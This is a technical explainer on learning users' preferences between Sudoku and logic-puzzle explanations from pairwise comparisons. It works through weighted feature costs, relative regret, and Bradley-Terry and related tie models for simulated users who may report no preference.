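# Learning a user's preferences between explanations from pairwise comparisons with an indifference option

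## Explanations, features and preference weights

Preference elicitation is the study of how to find out what a person wants by asking questions and fitting a numerical model to the answers. Researchers have recently applied it to explanations. A program that solves puzzles or draws up staff rosters can often explain the same conclusion in many ways, and people differ in which explanation they find easiest to follow. To learn a user's preferences, the program shows two explanations at a time, and the user picks one or answers that neither is better. From these answers, the program estimates how much each property of an explanation matters to that user.

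The method has two mathematical parts. A response model, here an extension of the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, gives the probability of each possible answer, and a fitting rule turns answers into estimates of the user's preferences. In the work on explanations, the response model is mainly used to simulate users for testing, while learning uses a different, simpler rule. The central paper, *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2026), tests the method on Sudoku and on logic-grid puzzles, where the solver uses written clues to work out, for example, which diner ate which pasta with which sauce.

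### One cell, two explanations

Sudoku is an example of a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of variables, a range of values for each, and constraints on how the values may combine. The variables are the 81 cells, the values are the digits 1 to 9, and the constraints require every row, column and 3×3 block to contain nine different digits. A fact is a cell together with its digit. An explanation step is a set of known facts and constraints from which one new fact follows, and the user is shown that set as the reason for the new fact.

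To find an explanation step, a solver combines the known facts and the constraints with the negation of the fact to be explained. This set is contradictory, and the solver reduces it to a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which is contradictory but would become consistent if any one member were removed. Without the negation, that subset is a non-redundant explanation of the fact. *Step-Wise Explanations of Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Bogaerts, Gamba and colleagues, 2020) showed that these subsets and the non-redundant explanations of a fact match one to one.

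A contradictory collection can have many such subsets. Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020) note in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems* that the number of explanations per fact grows so quickly with the number of constraints that it is infeasible to list them all and choose. Foschini and colleagues illustrate the choice with two explanations of why the Sudoku cell in row 7, column 7 must hold a 6.

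Explanation A uses only the cell's own block. The other eight cells in the block already hold 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, so the cell must be 6. The explanation uses eight facts and one constraint.

Explanation B is based on the row, which must contain a 6. The bottom-left and bottom-middle blocks each already have a 6 in another row, so the row's 6 can't go in either block. Two of the row's three cells in the bottom-right block hold 7 and 2, so the 6 must go in the third. B uses four facts and three constraints (the row and two blocks).

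B is smaller, with seven items to A's nine. A common approach picks the explanation step that uses the fewest facts and constraints, so it would select B. Foschini and colleagues judge A easier to understand. They offer no measurement to support this, but anyone who works through both will probably see why. A practised player who scans the grid one digit at a time may well prefer B, and this kind of disagreement between users is the reason to learn their preferences.

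### Features, cost and utility

To compare explanations numerically, the system describes each explanation y by a list of numbers φ(y), its features. Some papers call them sub-objectives. With just two features, the number of facts and the number of constraints, A becomes (8, 1) and B becomes (4, 3). Each user has preference weights w, one positive number per feature, and the cost of an explanation is the weighted sum

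w·φ(y) = w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y) + … + wₚφₚ(y).

Utility is minus the cost, so the best explanation under given weights is the one with the lowest cost and the highest utility. In the full system, the search for the best explanation covers every cell still unexplained, so the weights determine which cell to explain next as well as how to explain it.

Let f be the weight of a fact and c the weight of a constraint. Then A has total weight 8f + c and B has total weight 4f + 3c. The user prefers the explanation with the lower total weight, so they prefer A when 8f + c < 4f + 3c, which simplifies to c > 2f. The two tie at c = 2f, and the user prefers B when c < 2f.

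| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 8 | 4 |
| Constraints | 1 | 3 |
| Cost if f = 1, c = 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Cost if f = 1, c = 5 | 13 | 19 |
| Cost if f = 1, c = 60 | 68 | 184 |

Only the ratio of the weights matters for the ranking. Doubling both f and c doubles every cost and leaves the order alone.

Two features are too coarse for real use, since they treat a neighbouring digit and a digit on the far side of the grid as equally hard to take in. Foschini and colleagues use twelve for Sudoku. Three count facts by whether they are adjacent to the explained cell (in its row, column or block) and whether they show the same digit. Six count row, column and block constraints, with separate counts for those that contain the explained cell and those that do not. The last three count the adjacent facts again by whether they come from a block, a row or a column. With these features,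 A has eight adjacent facts with other digits and one adjacent block constraint. B has two adjacent facts with other digits, two distant facts with the same digit, one adjacent row constraint and two distant block constraints. Logic-grid puzzles have a similar list of twelve features, based on clues and the puzzle's implicit rules.

### Weights set by hand

Before anyone learned the weights from data, the designers of these systems chose the cost function by hand. The first step-wise system, by Bogaerts and colleagues, explained logic-grid puzzles. Besides the clues, such puzzles have two kinds of implicit rule: bijectivity (each diner has exactly one sauce, and each sauce one diner) and transitivity (if Angie chose arrabbiata, and arrabbiata came with farfalle, then Angie ate farfalle). The cost of a step was the number of facts plus the number of constraints plus a surcharge. The surcharge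 was zero for a step that used one implicit rule alone, 20 for a step that combined several implicit rules, and 20 per clue for any step that used clues. The designers picked 20 so that the surcharge would outweigh the number of facts and constraints in any reasonable explanation. One reason for the function's general shape was that, in the puzzles they had met, human solvers never needed to combine two clues to make progress.

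Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns (2021), in *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization*, instead used a plain weighted sum, with small weights for known facts and large ones for constraints, to discourage using a constraint where a known fact would do. A longer paper of the same title (Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns, 2023) set the weights at 1 per fact and 60 per constraint for Sudoku and most other puzzles, and at 100 per clue for logic-grid puzzles. The last row of the table uses these weights, and A has a much lower total.

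But A would also win with a constraint weight of 3. The two weights give different rankings for some other pairs. With a weight of 60, an explanation with 12 facts and 2 constraints has a lower cost than one with 5 facts and 3 constraints, 132 against 185. With a weight of 3, the second has the lower cost, 14 against 18. The experiments of Gamba and colleagues don't show which weight is right for a given reader, because they measure how quickly the solver explains a puzzle and the cost of its explanations under the chosen weights, not whether readers share those weights. Bogaerts and colleagues described the measurement of interpretability as problem-specific and often subjective, and left the search for a good cost function to other research. Their 2020 conference paper had already listed learning one from user traces as future work.

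Asking users to set the weights themselves would not help much. With twelve features, a user would have to say how many nearby digits one distant block constraint is worth, then do the same for every other feature, and few people know such numbers. Users can, however, look at two marked-up grids and say which is easier to follow. Foschini and colleagues cite earlier elicitation research for the claim that pairwise comparison limits cognitive load. Their own experiments do not include a group that sets weights directly, so the claim rests on that earlier research and on the fact that it seems plausible for a user facing twelve unfamiliar quantities.

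If a user picks A over B and answers without error, the choice shows only that c is more than 2f. The pair with 12 and 5 facts would then show whether c is above or below 7f. Each answer rules out some of the remaining possible weights, and a modest number of well-chosen pairs can narrow the range considerably.

### The case for a weighted sum, and its price

The strongest reason for a linear cost is computational. The algorithm of Gamba and colleagues alternates between two solvers. The first gives each fact and constraint a variable that is 1 if the explanation uses it and 0 if not, and finds the lowest-cost collection that meets all the requirements discovered so far. The second checks whether that collection contradicts the negation of the new fact. If it does not, the failure yields another requirement and the first solver runs again. The first collection to pass the check is the lowest-cost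 explanation. The first solver is a mixed integer programming solver, and such solvers are heavily optimised for weighted sums. Since each feature is a count of the 0-1 variables, the solver can minimise w·φ(y) unchanged. The correctness proof covers any computable cost function, but in practice the solver limits which ones can be used.

Optimisation affects the quality of explanations, because good weights are of little use if the system cannot find the explanation they favour. Gamba and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that takes whatever minimal unsatisfiable subset the solver finds for each fact and keeps the one with the lowest cost. The simpler method often missed explanations with a very low cost of about 60, which is the cost of a single constraint.

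Foschini and colleagues add that psychological research on decision making supports linear models. That may be true on average, but a weighted sum adds the same penalty for a fact whatever else the explanation contains. Bogaerts and colleagues observed that for a constraint as intuitive as bijectivity, the number of facts hardly matters. Explanation A is similar, because a reader can take in a nearly full block at a glance, whereas eight digits spread over three constraints would take real effort. Finer features reduce the problem, because a user can have a low weight for adjacent facts, but they cannot make that weight low only when the explanation uses a single constraint. A sum of counts also cannot reproduce the extra penalty in the 2020 system, which is zero for one implicit rule and jumps to 20 when a second is added. A designer could add a feature that equals 1 whenever a step combines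 constraints, but somebody would have to anticipate the interaction, which brings back some of the hand-crafting. Foschini and colleagues leave non-linear utilities to future work and warn that they tend to take more computation to optimise.

### The elicitation loop

The learning procedure comes from constructive preference elicitation, a framework that Dragone, Teso and Passerini proposed in 2017 for problems with too many solutions to list. A solver constructs the options that the user compares. It starts from a rough guess, for example with every weight equal to 1, and then repeats four steps:

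1. Pick a problem. For explanations this is a puzzle in some state of completion, with its constraints, the facts known so far and the facts still to explain.
2. Generate two explanations, using the current weights to decide which pair is worth showing. Such a pair is a query.
3. Ask the user, who makes a clear choice or reports no preference.
4. After a clear choice, update the weights so that explanations like the chosen one become cheaper relative to those like the rejected one.

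Suppose the first query compares A with B. With all weights at 1, the program rates B (7) as better than A (9). If the user picks A, the update increases the weight of constraints relative to facts, and after enough answers of this kind the program will also rank A first. If the user reports no preference, Foschini and colleagues' version of the loop leaves the weights unchanged.

After each query, the program moves one fact from the unexplained set to the known set, and when it finishes a puzzle, it draws another at random. It uses a single set of weights for all the puzzles. This assumes that a user's preferences stay the same from puzzle to puzzle and from a nearly empty grid to an almost full one. The assumption is convenient but probably not quite true for someone who is getting better at Sudoku while answering the queries.

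### Relative regret

Comparing learned weights with a user's true weights w* number by number would be misleading, since very different weights can pick the same explanation. Foschini and colleagues measure the consequences of the weights instead. Let y be the explanation that the learned weights pick, and y* the one that is best under the true weights. Relative regret is the extra true cost of y as a fraction of the true cost of y*:

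relative regret = (w*·φ(y) − w*·φ(y*)) / (w*·φ(y*)).

Suppose a user's true weights are 1 for a fact and 5 for a constraint, and A and B are the only candidates. The best explanation for this user is A, with a cost of 13. If the learned weights are still equal, the program picks B, whose true cost is 19. Relative regret is then (19 − 13)/13, or about 0.46, meaning that the chosen explanation costs 46% more than the best one. If the program has instead learned a constraint weight of 3, the estimate is still wrong, but the program picks A and regret is zero. Relative regret can also exceed 1. For a user whose true constraint weight is 60, choosing B gives (184 − 68)/68, or about 1.7.

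To score a whole puzzle, Foschini and colleagues follow the sequence of steps that is best under the true weights, w*. At each point in that sequence, they find the step that is best under the learned weights and compute its regret. They then average these regrets. The next point always comes from the user's best sequence, so a poor choice does not affect later points. Because nobody knows w* for a real person, relative regret can be computed only for simulated users, whose true weights the experimenter sets in advance.

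## From a utility difference to a choice or no preference

The simulated user answers at random, with the probability of each answer depending on the utility difference between the two explanations. This response model allows for the fact that people misjudge close pairs and sometimes see no difference worth reporting. A simulated user that always picked the explanation with the lower true cost would make learning look easier than it is.

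The utility difference d is the utility of the first explanation minus the utility of the second. Since utility is the negative of cost, d also equals the cost of the second explanation minus the cost of the first. A positive d means the first explanation is better for this user, and the gap |d| measures how much better.

### A choice from noisy utilities

Suppose a user must pick one of the two explanations and senses their utilities with some error, as u₁ + e₁ and u₂ + e₂, with new and independent errors at every query. The user picks whichever explanation seems better. They therefore pick the first when u₁ + e₁ > u₂ + e₂, which is equivalent to e₂ < e₁ + d, where d = u₁ − u₂.

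How often this happens depends on the distribution of the errors. The Bradley-Terry model follows if both errors have a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve. The probability that an error is at most x is then exp(−exp(−αx)), where α is the choice steepness. Each error has a standard deviation of about 1.28/α, so a user with a large α perceives utilities accurately.

To derive the probability, hold e₁ fixed and write t for exp(−αe₁). The chance that e₂ falls below e₁ + d is then exp(−t·exp(−αd)). Now let e₁ vary. Under the Gumbel distribution, t is a positive random number with density exp(−t), and averaging over it gives

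P(first) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t) · exp(−t·exp(−αd)) dt = 1/(1 + exp(−αd)).

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model for paired comparisons in 1952. With α = 1, a user picks the better explanation 73% of the time at a utility gap of 1, 88% at a gap of 2 and 99.3% at a gap of 5. At a gap of zero, the user is equally likely to pick either explanation.

The probability of picking the first explanation divided by the probability of picking the second is exp(αd), so the logarithm of these odds is αd. *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, a guide to a statistics package, uses this form for contests, where the log-odds that one competitor beats another equal the difference between their strengths. The analyst estimates a separate strength for each competitor from its results. An explanation's strength is instead α times its utility, which comes from its features. Twelve weights are therefore enough to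 give a probability for any pair of Sudoku explanations, including ones that nobody has compared before.

Psychology gives no particular reason to assume Gumbel errors. Normally distributed errors lead to the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which has a very similar curve but no closed formula. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), a survey of derivations, recounts that when its lead author was asked at a conference why he had preferred Bradley-Terry to Thurstone's model, he gave a vague reply about analytic niceness and simplicity. That is a good reason to use it in a simulation. The survey also covers derivations from maximum entropy and from the Choice Axiom, which requires the odds between two options to be the same whatever else is on offer, so the formula can be justified without assuming Gumbel errors.

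### Adding the no-preference answer

The two Bradley-Terry probabilities add up to 1 and leave no room for a third answer. Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, needed one, because their system for recommending items such as computers and houses let users report indifference. Their simulated user first goes through a separate random step, which ends in indifference with probability

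P(no preference) = exp(−β|d|).

This equals 1 when the two utilities are the same and falls towards 0 as the gap grows in either direction. The parameter β is the indifference decay, and a larger β means a faster fall. A user who is not indifferent then chooses by Bradley-Terry. The other two probabilities are therefore

P(first) = (1 − exp(−β|d|)) / (1 + exp(−αd)),

P(second) = (1 − exp(−β|d|)) / (1 + exp(αd)).

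The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each choice given that the user makes one, so it has to be multiplied by 1 − exp(−β|d|), the probability that the user makes a choice. Without this factor, the three probabilities would add up to more than 1. The factor is easy to forget because papers usually print the Bradley-Terry and indifference formulas separately.

To produce one answer, the program goes through these steps:

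1. Compute d from the two explanations' features and the true weights w*.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below exp(−β|d|), answer "no preference" and stop.
3. Otherwise draw a new random number. If it is below 1/(1 + exp(−αd)), pick the first explanation, and if not, pick the second.

Every answer uses fresh random draws, so a simulated user who sees the same pair twice can answer differently. The order of the explanations doesn't affect how likely each is to be chosen, because swapping them changes the sign of d and swaps the probabilities of choosing the first and the second. The model therefore cannot represent a person who tends to pick whatever is on the left.

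Guo and Sanner acknowledge that many other formulas would behave similarly. They chose the exponential because its logarithm is linear in utility, as the Bradley-Terry log-odds are. The exponential also has a natural interpretation. If the user reports no preference whenever |d| is below a personal threshold, and that threshold varies from query to query with an exponential distribution of mean 1/β, then the probability that they report no preference is exp(−β|d|).

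On this reading, the user in the indifference step compares the threshold with the true utility gap, which they apparently know without error. In the choice step, the same user perceives the utilities with noise and may choose the explanation with lower utility. Oddly, a user in this model can therefore know exactly how far apart two explanations are without being sure which is better. Models that derive ties and choices from the same noisy utilities avoid this problem.

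Guo and Sanner use the model only to generate the simulated user's answers. Their learning program assumes a hard threshold, with no randomness in the answers. They chose this mismatch to test whether learning still works when users do not behave according to the program's assumptions.

### The two Sudoku explanations again

If a user's true weights are 0.25 per fact and 1 per constraint, explanation A, with eight facts and one constraint, has a weighted total of 8 × 0.25 + 1 = 3. Explanation B, with four facts and three constraints, has a weighted total of 4 × 0.25 + 3 = 4. If A comes first in the query, d = 4 − 3 = 1.

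With α = β = 1, the chance of no preference is exp(−1) = 0.368. The remaining 0.632 is the chance of a clear choice, which Bradley-Terry splits between A and B in the proportions 0.731 to 0.269. The user therefore picks A with probability 0.632 × 0.731 = 0.462 and B with probability 0.632 × 0.269 = 0.170. Although this user prefers A, more than half of their answers are B or no preference.

Changing one parameter at a time shows what each of them does to the same pair:

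| α | β | No preference | Picks A | Picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.462 | 0.170 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.628 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.726 | 0.267 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.987 | 0.007 |

Raising α moves clear choices from B to A without changing the number of no-preference answers. Raising β makes the user choose A or B almost every time. When α stays at 1, this also increases the share of wrong answers from 17% to 27%, because the user has to guess in cases where they would previously have reported no preference.

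If each fact has weight f and each constraint has weight c, the utility difference between A and B is (4f + 3c) − (8f + c) = 2c − 4f. A noisy user's choice of A makes it more probable, but not certain, that c is more than 2f. A no-preference answer has probability exp(−2β|c − 2f|), so it is evidence that the weights are near the line c = 2f, but not of which side they are on.

### How the answers change with the gap

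The next table shows the response probabilities for a user with α = β = 1 as the difference in utility grows from zero to a large value. Some rows do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Utility gap | No preference | Picks the better | Picks the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 60.7% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| 0.88 | 41.5% | 41.4% | 17.2% |
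| 1 | 36.8% | 46.2% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 76.2% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 90.5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |

The top row holds for any α and β. When two explanations have exactly the same cost, exp(−β·0) = 1, so the user always reports no preference, however different the explanations look. For example, a user with weights 0.25 and 0.5 has a cost of 2.5 for both A and B and would never choose between them. This is a strong assumption, because a real person with no reason to favour either grid might still click on one, and the model assigns that zero probability. The probability of reporting no preference also falls sharply from its peak, by about β|d| for small gaps, although one might expect it to stay flat near the peak because users don't notice tiny differences.

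When α and β are both 1, the probability of picking the better explanation simplifies. Write x for |d|. Then

P(better) = (1 − exp(−x)) / (1 + exp(−x)) = tanh(x/2),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 towards 1 as x grows from zero. The probability of picking the worse explanation is exp(−x) times this. It rises at first and then falls, because at a tiny gap the user hardly ever chooses, and at a wide gap they hardly ever choose wrongly. To find the peak, write t for exp(−x), so that

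P(worse) = t(1 − t)/(1 + t).

Setting the derivative to zero gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is t = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The gap is then −ln(0.414), about 0.88, and the probability there is 3 − 2√2, or 17.2%. At the same gap, picking the better explanation overtakes no preference as the most common answer, because setting tanh(x/2) equal to exp(−x) gives the same quadratic. The A and B example has a gap of 1, so it is close to the hardest case for this user.

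The 17.2% worst case depends on the parameters. If β is five times α, the user chooses an explanation even when the two are much closer in utility, and the worst case rises to about 35%.

Among the clear choices, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. P(first) and P(second) share the factor 1 − exp(−β|d|), which cancels in their ratio, so the odds are again exp(αd). Dropping the no-preference answers therefore leaves ordinary Bradley-Terry data, but it discards evidence about the size of the gap, since a no-preference answer is much more likely when the gap is small.

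### Only the ratio of β to α has a meaning of its own

Multiplying all of a user's weights by 10 multiplies every utility difference d by 10. If α and β are divided by 10 at the same time, the products αd and β|d| stay the same. The probabilities of the three answers depend only on those products, so they don't change. For the same reason, a user with weights 0.25 and 1 and α = β = 1 is indistinguishable from a user with weights 25 and 100 and α = β = 0.01.

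So one can't tell how noisy a user is from α = 1 without knowing the scale of the weights. An experimenter can fix α at 1 without losing generality if the weights can take any scale. Fixing β at 1 as well restricts the model, because it sets the ratio β/α to 1.

That ratio has a meaning that does not involve units of utility. Let p be the share of a user's clear choices that go to the better explanation, for pairs with some given gap. Bradley-Terry makes (1 − p)/p equal to exp(−α|d|), and raising both sides to the power β/α gives

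P(no preference) = ((1 − p)/p)^(β/α).

Suppose that when a user chooses, they pick the better explanation 80% of the time, so (1 − p)/p = 0.25. If β/α is 1, they should report no preference on 25% of such pairs. If the ratio is 0.5, they should do so on 50%, and if it is 2, on about 6%. An experimenter could therefore estimate the ratio from the user's answers, and could test the model by checking whether the same ratio fits both easy and hard pairs. It would be difficult to collect enough pairs with the same gap, because a person who sees one pair repeatedly will remember their earlier answers.

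Doubling a user's weights changes neither the order of the explanations nor relative regret, but with α and β fixed it makes the simulated user more decisive. With weights 0.5 and 2, the gap between A and B is 2, and no-preference answers drop from 37% to 14%. With the weights 1 and 60 that Gamba and colleagues set by hand, the gap would be 116, and the user would practically always pick A. Gamba and colleagues used their weights only to rank explanations, so the scale didn't matter. Anyone who uses such weights as the true weights of a simulated user is also setting how often that user gives a no-preference answer or picks the worse explanation.

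### Settings in four sets of simulations

Later work took over Guo and Sanner's model for its simulated users. Teso, Passerini and Viappiani (2016), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning*, used it to test a method that builds new items, such as computer configurations, and does not need a ready-made list. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, used it for computer configurations and for route planning, and Foschini and colleagues brought it to explanations. The settings differ mainly in the true weights:

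| Simulation | True weights | α | β | Additional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Sanner | Uniform from 1 to 100, or normal around a mean from that range | 1 | 1 | None |
| Teso and colleagues | Uniform from 1 to 100, or normal with mean 25 and standard deviation 25/3; also both with 80% of weights set to zero | 1 | 1 | None |
| Defresne and colleagues | Computers: normal as above with 80% zeros. Routes: five weights that add up to 1 | Not stated | Not stated | None stated |
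| Foschini and colleagues | 10 to the power j, with j uniform from −2 to 2 | Not stated | 1 | 10% wrong labels |

In Guo and Sanner's simulations, each possible value of an attribute, such as each computer manufacturer, has its own weight. If two items differ in a single attribute, the gap between their utilities is the difference between two random numbers from 1 to 100, which averages 33. Averaging exp(−|d|) over such pairs gives a no-preference rate of 2%, and the same calculation for wrong choices gives just under 1%. With α = β = 1 and weights this large, the user's answers on randomly selected pairs are almost free of noise. But a learning program tends to ask about items that are close in utility, so it would get more no-preference answers than these averages suggest.

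Teso and colleagues followed Guo and Sanner in keeping α and β at 1. Their normal distribution puts the weights closer together, which raises the no-preference rate for a random change in one attribute to about 7%. Their sparse users, who represent people with strong views on a few attributes and none on most of the others, are a bigger departure. When 80% of the weights are zero, nearly two thirds of the changes within one attribute replace one zero weight with another. The utility difference is then exactly zero, so the model always returns no preference. The overall no-preference rate is about 64%, compared with 2% for the dense uniform weights, with the same α and β.

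Defresne and colleagues give no values for α or β, although they describe their protocol as a replication of the earlier ones. For route planning, they report that simulated users were indifferent 8.0% of the time when the program ignored variety among the options and 0.7% of the time when it drew the two routes from different clusters. If β was 1, an average rate of 0.7% requires an average utility gap of at least 5. That seems large for routes of about ten legs, where each leg scores between 0 and 1 on criteria such as distance and fuel, and the weights add up to 1. The simulation may have used a larger β or a different scale.

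Defresne and colleagues count a simulated user as satisfied when the user is indifferent between the recommended solution and the truly best one. If that indifference comes from the same exponential formula, a smaller β would also make users easier to satisfy, and the score would improve even if the learning did not. The learning itself uses Bradley-Terry without the indifference step, and after a no-preference answer the program asks a new query.

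### The simulated users for explanations

Foschini and colleagues wanted users with clear preferences for some features, so they drew the weights on a logarithmic scale. A weight is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 10 and 100. They set β to 1.

Suppose two Sudoku explanations have the same features except that one uses an extra fact from outside the explained cell's row, column and block. This fact adds to a single feature, and the utility difference equals that feature's weight. The chance of no preference is exp(−100), or about 4 in 10⁴⁴, at a weight of 100, 37% at a weight of 1, and 99% at a weight of 0.01. The user almost never overlooks the extra fact at the highest of these weights and hardly ever reacts to it at the lowest. Averaged over the distribution of weights, the chance of no preference is about 44%.

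Most pairs differ in several features, and the feature with the largest weight tends to determine the choice. With twelve independent weights, 97% of simulated users have at least one weight above 10. If two explanations differ only by one extra item of a feature with a weight of 10, the chance of indifference is 0.005%. These users resemble people with strict priorities, who look at one or two features and barely notice the rest. Some Sudoku players may be like that, but it seems unlikely that most are. Users who care moderately about every feature would be rare in this simulation.

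The 10% error rate departs from Guo and Sanner. Under Bradley-Terry with α = 1, the chance of a wrong choice is about 1 in 22,000 at a gap of 10 and practically zero at a gap of 100. Such gaps are common with weights of up to 100, so on many queries the users would almost never choose wrongly. Foschini and colleagues argue that "real users make errors constantly, regardless of sub-objective distance", and they follow Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on reinforcement learning from human preferences. This is sensible, because someone can click on the wrong grid by accident on an easy pair as well as on a hard one.

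It is less clear how the flat error fits with the rest of the model. The paper describes the simulated user as Bradley-Terry with indifference, but it gives neither a value for α nor a formula for the choice step. The 10% could replace Bradley-Terry, so that a user who is not indifferent picks the better explanation 90% of the time. Or it could come on top, so that the user chooses by Bradley-Terry and the program then reverses one clear choice in ten. For A and B with a gap of 1, the two versions give these answers, with α = 1 where it applies:

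| Version | No preference | Picks A | Picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat error replaces Bradley-Terry | 0.368 | 0.569 | 0.063 |
| Flat error on top of Bradley-Terry | 0.368 | 0.433 | 0.199 |

The versions agree at wide gaps, where 90% of answers are right and 10% are wrong, but they differ on close pairs. If the flat error replaces Bradley-Terry, the odds that a clear choice favours the better explanation are 9 to 1 at every gap. A clear choice is then evidence of which explanation is better, but not of how much better it is. Only the no-preference answers would depend on the size of the gap, and the learning loop does not use them. Wrong answers would also become more frequent as pairs get easier, rising from almost none at a tiny gap to 10% at a wide one, because users would answer "no preference" on most of the hard pairs.

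It is also unclear whether β acts on raw or normalised features. Foschini and colleagues write the indifference formula in terms of the plain feature counts and describe normalisation, which rescales the features to comparable ranges, only as part of the weight update. This suggests that the simulated user judges raw counts. The README of ML-KULeuven's *MACHOP*, the code that accompanies the paper, lists four normalisation settings for an experiment but does not describe the scale of the user's utilities or the choice step.

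The scale of the counts strongly affects how often users have no preference. Suppose two explanations differ only in the number of facts of one kind, eight versus four, and this count has a weight of 1. With raw counts, the utility gap is 4 and the chance of no preference is 1.8%. If the program first divided both counts by the larger one, they would become 1 and 0.5, reducing the gap to 0.5 and raising the chance to 61%.

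None of the four papers estimated β from people's answers. Guo and Sanner wrote that both α and β must be fitted to a specific user or population, but assumed a value of 1 for their simulations. Teso and colleagues adopted that value. Foschini and colleagues also set β to 1, but their weights cover a very different range, so the same value describes a different kind of user. They recorded no-preference answers from thirty real Sudoku players in 14% to 23% of the evaluation comparisons on average, but did not use these answers to fit β.

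## Other probability models for ties

Guo and Sanner's simulated user decides whether to report no preference and which explanation to pick in two random steps with independent noise. Statisticians had been adding ties to paired-comparison models since at least 1959. Their models give different no-preference rates at the same utility difference d, and some also change how reliable the clear choices are. In the formulas below, α is still the choice steepness, and ε is a threshold in units of utility.

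### A fixed threshold

The simplest rule is deterministic. The user reports no preference if |d| ≤ ε, picks the first explanation if d > ε, and picks the second if d < −ε. *Efficient pairwise preference elicitation allowing for indifference* (2017) uses this rule with a separate ε for each user.

Guo and Sanner's learning program uses this rule with a threshold of ε = 10. Its update step comes from TrueSkill, a system for rating players of games, and adds a little Gaussian noise to each weight before applying the threshold. Even with this noise, the program's model of the user differs greatly from the simulated user. At a utility gap of 5, the program's rule gives no preference, while the simulated user with β = 1 gives that answer only 0.7% of the time. When this user picks one of two items, the program tends to infer a gap above 10, which may be far too large. Guo and Sanner's best method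 for choosing queries still lowered the average loss with every additional answer.

A fixed threshold makes indifference intransitive. Suppose a user has ε = 1 and a weight of 0.6 per fact, and compares three explanations that differ only in using four, five and six facts. The scores for four and five facts differ by 0.6, as do those for five and six, so the user reports no preference in either comparison. But the scores for four and six differ by 1.2, so the user picks the explanation with four. Duncan Luce introduced semiorders in 1956 to describe preferences like these. In a semiorder, one option ranks above another only if its score is higher by more than a fixed margin.

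A learning program should therefore not treat "no preference" as "equal utility". If it did, it would conclude from the first answer that a fact does not reduce utility, and the third answer would contradict that. When answers are noisy, the intransitive pattern appears only with some probability. An exponential user with α = β = 1 and the same weight of 0.6 gives these three answers about 16% of the time.

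### Thresholds with noise

A more realistic user has a threshold but misjudges the gap. In the model usually credited to Glenn and David (1960), the user perceives the difference as d plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, and reports no preference when the perceived difference lies between −ε and ε. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

P(first) = Φ((d − ε)/s),

P(second) = Φ((−d − ε)/s),

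and the remaining probability goes to no preference. The same idea appears in *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a thesis at Virginia Polytechnic Institute. Some methods of the time did not let judges declare a tie, and others ignored ties or divided them between the two items. The thesis objects that to prohibit ties is to assume that a judge can perceive every difference, however small.

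Rao and Kupper (1967) kept the threshold and replaced the normal error with a logistic one. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution, so this model turns into Bradley-Terry when ε is zero. Its probabilities are

P(first) = 1/(1 + exp(−α(d − ε))),

P(second) = 1/(1 + exp(α(d + ε))),

P(no preference) = sinh(αε) / (cosh(αε) + cosh(αd)),

where sinh(x) and cosh(x) are half the difference and half the sum of exp(x) and exp(−x). As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, recount, Rao and Kupper had in mind judges whose perception is not sharp enough to detect small differences.

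The choice of noise distribution makes little practical difference. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, wrote that the normal and logistic models without ties give very similar results in applications. The logistic model's formulas are easier to handle, and Bradley preferred that model partly because it had more extensions.

In both models, a single noisy perception of the difference between two explanations determines whether the user picks one or reports no preference. This makes the picks more reliable, because the user picks the worse explanation only when the perceived difference passes the threshold on the wrong side. If the user misjudges in favor of the worse explanation but the perceived difference stays within the threshold, they report no preference.

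The two Sudoku explanations A and B have d = 1 in favour of A. With α = 1 and ε = 0.96, a Rao-Kupper user reports no preference 37% of the time, picks A 51% of the time and picks B 12% of the time. The exponential user with α = β = 1 has the same no-preference rate but picks A 46% of the time and B 17%. Among clear choices, the odds in favour of A are 4.1 to 1 for the Rao-Kupper user and 2.7 to 1 for the exponential user. At d = 3, the odds are 47 to 1 and 20 to 1, respectively.

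The Rao-Kupper model breaks the Choice Axiom, because adding a no-preference button changes the odds between A and B. An experimenter could test this by making one group of users choose from every pair and showing another group the same pairs with a no-preference button. For pairs with a gap of 1, the Rao-Kupper model predicts that the button reduces the share of wrong answers among choices of A or B from 27% to 19%, while the exponential model predicts no change. I would guess that the share falls somewhat with real people, since those who are unsure have a reason to use the button.

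The difference also matters when a program discards no-preference answers. If users follow Rao and Kupper's model, the remaining choices look more decisive than they should. Their log-odds are 1.4 at a gap of 1 and 3.9 at a gap of 3, compared with 1 and 3 under Bradley-Terry. Most of this distortion scales all the weights by a similar factor, which has little effect on the ranking of explanations.

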